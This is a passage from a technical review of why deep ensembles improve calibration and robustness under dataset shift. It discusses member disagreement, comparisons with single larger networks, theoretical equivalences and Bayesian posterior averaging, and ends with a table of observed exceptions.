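Distance between weights was a poor guide to how much networks' predictions differed, because sampled networks could lie far from the original in weight space and still make similar predictions. Fort and colleagues also found paths of low loss connecting two independent solutions, but the predictions changed along these paths, so connected solutions can still represent different functions.

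Fort and colleagues also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between five networks' predictions, which takes differences in confidence into account. This divergence is essentially the mutual information from the previous section. The table shows it on SVHN's house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The dropout value comes from Zamyatin and colleagues because Fort and colleagues published their dropout results only as plots.

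| Study | Networks compared | Divergence | Relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | Independent runs | 0.384 | 1 |
| | Random directions around one solution | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| | Snapshots from one run | 0.153 | 0.40 |
| | Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 0.23 |
| | Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 0.09 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Independent runs | 0.277 | 1 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.122 | 0.44 |
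| | BatchEnsemble | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The divergences are not comparable between the studies. The formula that Fort and colleagues printed doesn't divide by the number of networks, which could make their values five times larger but wouldn't affect the last column.

These Gaussians may also underestimate how much SWAG's samples disagree. Fort and colleagues repeatedly halved the learning rate while training the smaller networks, whereas SWAG keeps the learning rate fairly high so that the snapshots spread out. But a wider Gaussian also lowers the accuracy of the sampled networks and can make their averaged predictions underconfident, as SWAG's were on clean CIFAR-10 images.

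On corrupted images, independently trained networks again disagreed most, and the gap between them and the sampled networks widened as the shift increased. This fits the benchmark results, because averaging networks doesn't remove overconfidence when they all make the same overconfident mistake. Sampling around each member of an ensemble, the idea behind MultiSWAG, improved the results further.

Fort and colleagues also tested cyclical sampling, the approach behind cyclical SGLD, for three cycles of 50 epochs. It did well, but independently trained networks still disagreed with one another significantly more than the cyclical samples did on both CIFAR datasets.

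Independent runs differ in their starting weights and in the order of the training data. Fort and colleagues found that both contribute, but the starting weights matter more. For LoRA adapters, which all start from the same pretrained model, Wang and colleagues found that the data order matters more.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) offers a theory of why the runs learn different things. It assumes that the data have a "multi-view" structure, in which several features can each identify a class, as ears or a tail might identify a cat. One network tends to learn only some of these features, and its random start determines which ones. An ensemble is therefore more likely to have a member that can classify a cat whose ears are hidden. Ensembling provably improves accuracy on data with this structure, but the theory does not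 address calibration.

Later comparisons largely support the explanation. On sleep recordings, Sørensen and colleagues found that methods combining several separately trained solutions did best, but a single SWAG model improved NLL under shift by more than half as much as the ensemble did. Samples around one solution can therefore be more useful than their low disagreement in the 2019 experiments suggests.

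### Checking disagreement in trained models

Anyone with two or more trained networks can check whether an ensemble is likely to help:

1. Run every network on the same test inputs, both familiar and shifted, and save the probabilities.
2. For each pair, find the share of inputs with different predicted classes and divide it by the networks' average error rate.
3. Compute the mutual information as well, since two networks can choose the same class with very different confidence.
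4. Subtract the ensemble's NLL from the members' average NLL. This is the actual gain from averaging.

The disagreement between labels and the mutual information need no true labels. The error rate and the NLL do.

Two networks are enough for a first estimate of how much a larger ensemble would help. If averaging their predictions gives a Brier score 0.02 lower than the average of their individual scores, the formula above predicts reductions of about 0.032 for five networks and 0.036 for ten. This assumes that further training runs would differ from each other as much as the first two do.

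*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) counts the inputs that only one of two models classifies correctly. Pairs trained by different methods had more such inputs and made more efficient ensembles. A standard measure of similarity between the networks' internal activations was a poor indicator of whether their errors matched, so comparing predictions directly is better.

Other measures can predict errors better than disagreement does. In simulations, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that selecting cases for human review by disagreement alone caught fewer mistakes than selecting the same number by entropy. Adding members made the measure of disagreement more reliable, but could reduce how much it added to the average prediction. The paper therefore recommends checking whether disagreement adds anything to average confidence. Similarly, Zamyatin and colleagues found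 that dropout's predictions on house numbers varied a good deal, but its AUROC of 0.884 was no better than the single network's 0.893, while the ensemble reached 0.924.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

Abe and colleagues accept that disagreement among its members gives an ensemble better NLL and Brier scores than the members get individually, but they dispute that it provides anything a better single network could not. They first tested whether anything besides the members' own uncertainty makes them disagree more on shifted data.

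They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is zero when one class gets all the probability. With this measure,

$$U(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_m\bigl(p_m(k)\bigr)$$

For the tissue slide, the ensemble's uncertainty of 0.42 consists of 0.327 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.093 from their disagreement.

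Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. Overall, the members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images with the same average uncertainty across members, they disagreed almost equally on both kinds. The difference was either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that disagreement is not a separate sign of unfamiliar data. It is weaker evidence against a role for disagreement in calibration. A property of an image, such as blur, could both make each network uncertain and make the networks disagree. Comparing only equally uncertain inputs would then remove part of the effect under study.

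In a second experiment, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger WideResNet chosen to match its performance. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks with matched performance.

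Finally, they asked whether ensembles do better on shifted data than expected from their scores on familiar data. Among 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, a single network's accuracy on familiar data largely determined its accuracy on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same relationship, and the fitted lines differed by at most 1%. There was no visible difference in NLL or Brier score either, and Monte Carlo dropout gave no extra robustness.

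The test did not work with ordinary ECE as the calibration measure, because single networks' ECE on familiar data hardly predicted their ECE on shifted data. Abe and colleagues instead used the square root of a squared calibration error and again found no special advantage for ensembles.

These results are consistent with ensembles' large gains under shift. If shifted NLL typically improves by 0.03 for every 0.01 improvement on familiar data, an ensemble can gain three times as much under shift and still fall on the line for single networks. The results are also consistent with the 2019 test in which doubling a network's width did not help, because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that did match the ensemble. They acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to find, and still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model.

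### A theoretical equivalence and its limits

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a similar equivalence for a simplified model. It computes $D$ random features of each input and trains only the weights $\theta_i$ that combine them:

$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1 f_1(x) + \theta_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \theta_D f_D(x)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

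Here $f_i(x)$ is the $i$-th feature, whose random parameters stay fixed. The model is overparameterized when it has more features than training examples, so it can fit every example exactly. Dern and colleagues show that an infinite ensemble of such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble of $M$ models with $D$ features each behaves much like one model with $MD$ features.

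The disagreement among the members then has an unusual meaning. Their average is the infinitely wide model $h_\infty$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl[h(x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\bigr]$$

The variance of the ensemble members' predictions measures how far a prediction would typically move if the model became infinitely wide. It is proportional to a Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the features are Gaussian, but not in general. In a test with ReLU features, the two differed substantially. The members could therefore agree even where training data are scarce, because a wider model would make the same prediction.

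The theorem covers regression with fixed features and little or no penalty on large weights, but real networks learn their features. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* argues that, because of this feature learning, deep ensembles work very differently from ensembles of random features. Dern and colleagues did find that small neural-network ensembles and larger single networks performed similarly on California housing data, but that is only one regression task.

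In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with larger single language models, all trained on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. With carefully tuned penalties on the weights, they estimated that the loss of a single model would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. The loss of an ensemble of models with 300 million weights each would approach 3.34 as the number of members grew. An ensemble of three already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model.

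Training each member for longer with a weaker penalty lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, so the best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found the same on CIFAR-10.

Kim and colleagues then trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the 3.43 limit. A single small network can therefore achieve most of the ensemble's improvement, but ordinary training did not get there with a single network of any size. This supports Abe and colleagues' claim that a single network can match an ensemble, but not the idea that a larger network is always enough.

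The limits are estimates from fitted curves. The single-model limit varied by up to 0.02 between random seeds, well below the difference of 0.09. The result may not hold for calibration under dataset shift, because Kim and colleagues averaged logits rather than probabilities and measured loss on text similar to the training data.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and found that no single network with the same architecture performed as well. This result does not refute Abe and colleagues' argument, because the single networks were no larger than the ensemble members.

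### Why a closer posterior approximation can do worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a more exact approximation of the Bayesian posterior can do worse under dataset shift. This is evidence against the explanation that ensembles do well because they approximate the posterior. The reference method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampler that Seligmann and colleagues also used as a standard. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, a ResNet-20 averaged over the sampled posterior was 44% accurate, while a single network was 69% accurate. On clean images, the posterior average was better by more than five percentage points.

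"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" traces the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them cannot affect the training loss. The posterior distribution of these weights is therefore the same as their prior, and each posterior sample gives them random values. If noise later brightens the corners, these weights add random values to the inputs of the next layer.

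Ordinary training avoids this because its penalty on large weights pushes unused weights toward zero. The corner pixels then have little effect on the network's output, whatever their values.

The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relationship

$$\sum_{i} c_i x^{(i)} = c_0$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th input feature and the $c_i$ are constants. The data then say nothing about one combination of first-layer weights. As a test, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The single network was very robust to this noise, while the posterior average was not. Convolutional networks have a similar weakness when small patches of the training images follow such a relationship.

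Noise breaks these relationships, which fits the results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With a small convolutional network, the posterior average beat an ensemble of ten on clean images but did worse than a single network on most corruptions.

Izmailov and colleagues explain why methods that need less computation avoid the problem. Each member of a deep ensemble is trained in the ordinary way, so its unused weights are near zero. SWAG builds its Gaussian from weights visited during ordinary training, and dropout only modifies that training. An unused weight that has already shrunk to zero hardly moves between snapshots, so SWAG gives it almost no variance. SWAG's tendency to underestimate the posterior's variance in most directions may therefore protect it here.

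The prior partly explains why the posterior average does poorly under shift. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This made the posterior average much more robust and competitive with deep ensembles, though it still did worse than a single network on some corruptions. Their experiments used small networks because the sampler is slow, and no data augmentation because it does not fit easily into the Bayesian framework. Even so, the results show that closeness to the posterior under a standard prior cannot explain why ensembles do well under shift.

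### Exceptions that the explanations predict

If deep ensembles do better because their members disagree, separate training runs should help little when they end in nearly the same predictions. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found such a case in graph neural networks, which work on data such as road networks and molecules. Their predictions for each point use information from neighboring points.

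Vieira and colleagues measured an ensemble's benefit as $e^{\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{single}} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}}}$, the factor by which it raises the typical probability of the true answer. In earlier work, mostly on images, the increase was about 20%. On their graph classification tasks it was below 1%, and ten members did hardly better than five. By the same formula, Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble raised this probability by 13% on clean images and 75% at the strongest corruption.

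The graph networks computed almost the same function, even though their weights were different enough that averaging them generally gave a worse network than any one of them. Vieira and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this. If the members fit the same training points and their predictions change little between neighbors, they cannot disagree much at points well connected to the training data.

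Their traffic data are an even clearer exception. An ensemble of five lowered NLL only from 2.51 to 2.39, which is worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same distribution of speeds everywhere. A Bayesian graph network that samples weights around one solution scored 1.32. Sampling around one solution worked better here than separate training because the separate solutions made almost the same predictions.

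Large pretrained models may have a similar problem. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Kirsch showed in 2025 that disagreement between ensemble members can collapse in large models, so the ensemble behaves as if it had far fewer members.

The other exceptions have different causes.

| Observed exception | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble performed like a single network on CIFAR-10 | Its members' predictions were nearly identical |
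| Larger single transformers tended to beat ensembles of four smaller ones in Plex | A larger network can replace an ensemble |
| Accurate posterior samples did badly on corrupted images | The training data left some weights undetermined |
| An ensemble trained on right-handed writing was badly overconfident on left-handed writing | Averaging cannot remove errors that all members share |
| An ensemble improved NLL but not ECE on scrambled ad data | Jensen's inequality covers NLL, not ECE |
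| SWAG had the lowest ECE on the most corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Its underconfidence on clean images offset the later overconfidence |

The failure of the DistilBERT ensembles remains unexplained. Their members may have agreed too much, which could be tested by measuring disagreement between members in both these ensembles and the more successful wildlife-camera ensembles. If the DistilBERT networks disagreed as much, relative to their error rate, as the camera networks did, something else must have caused the failure.
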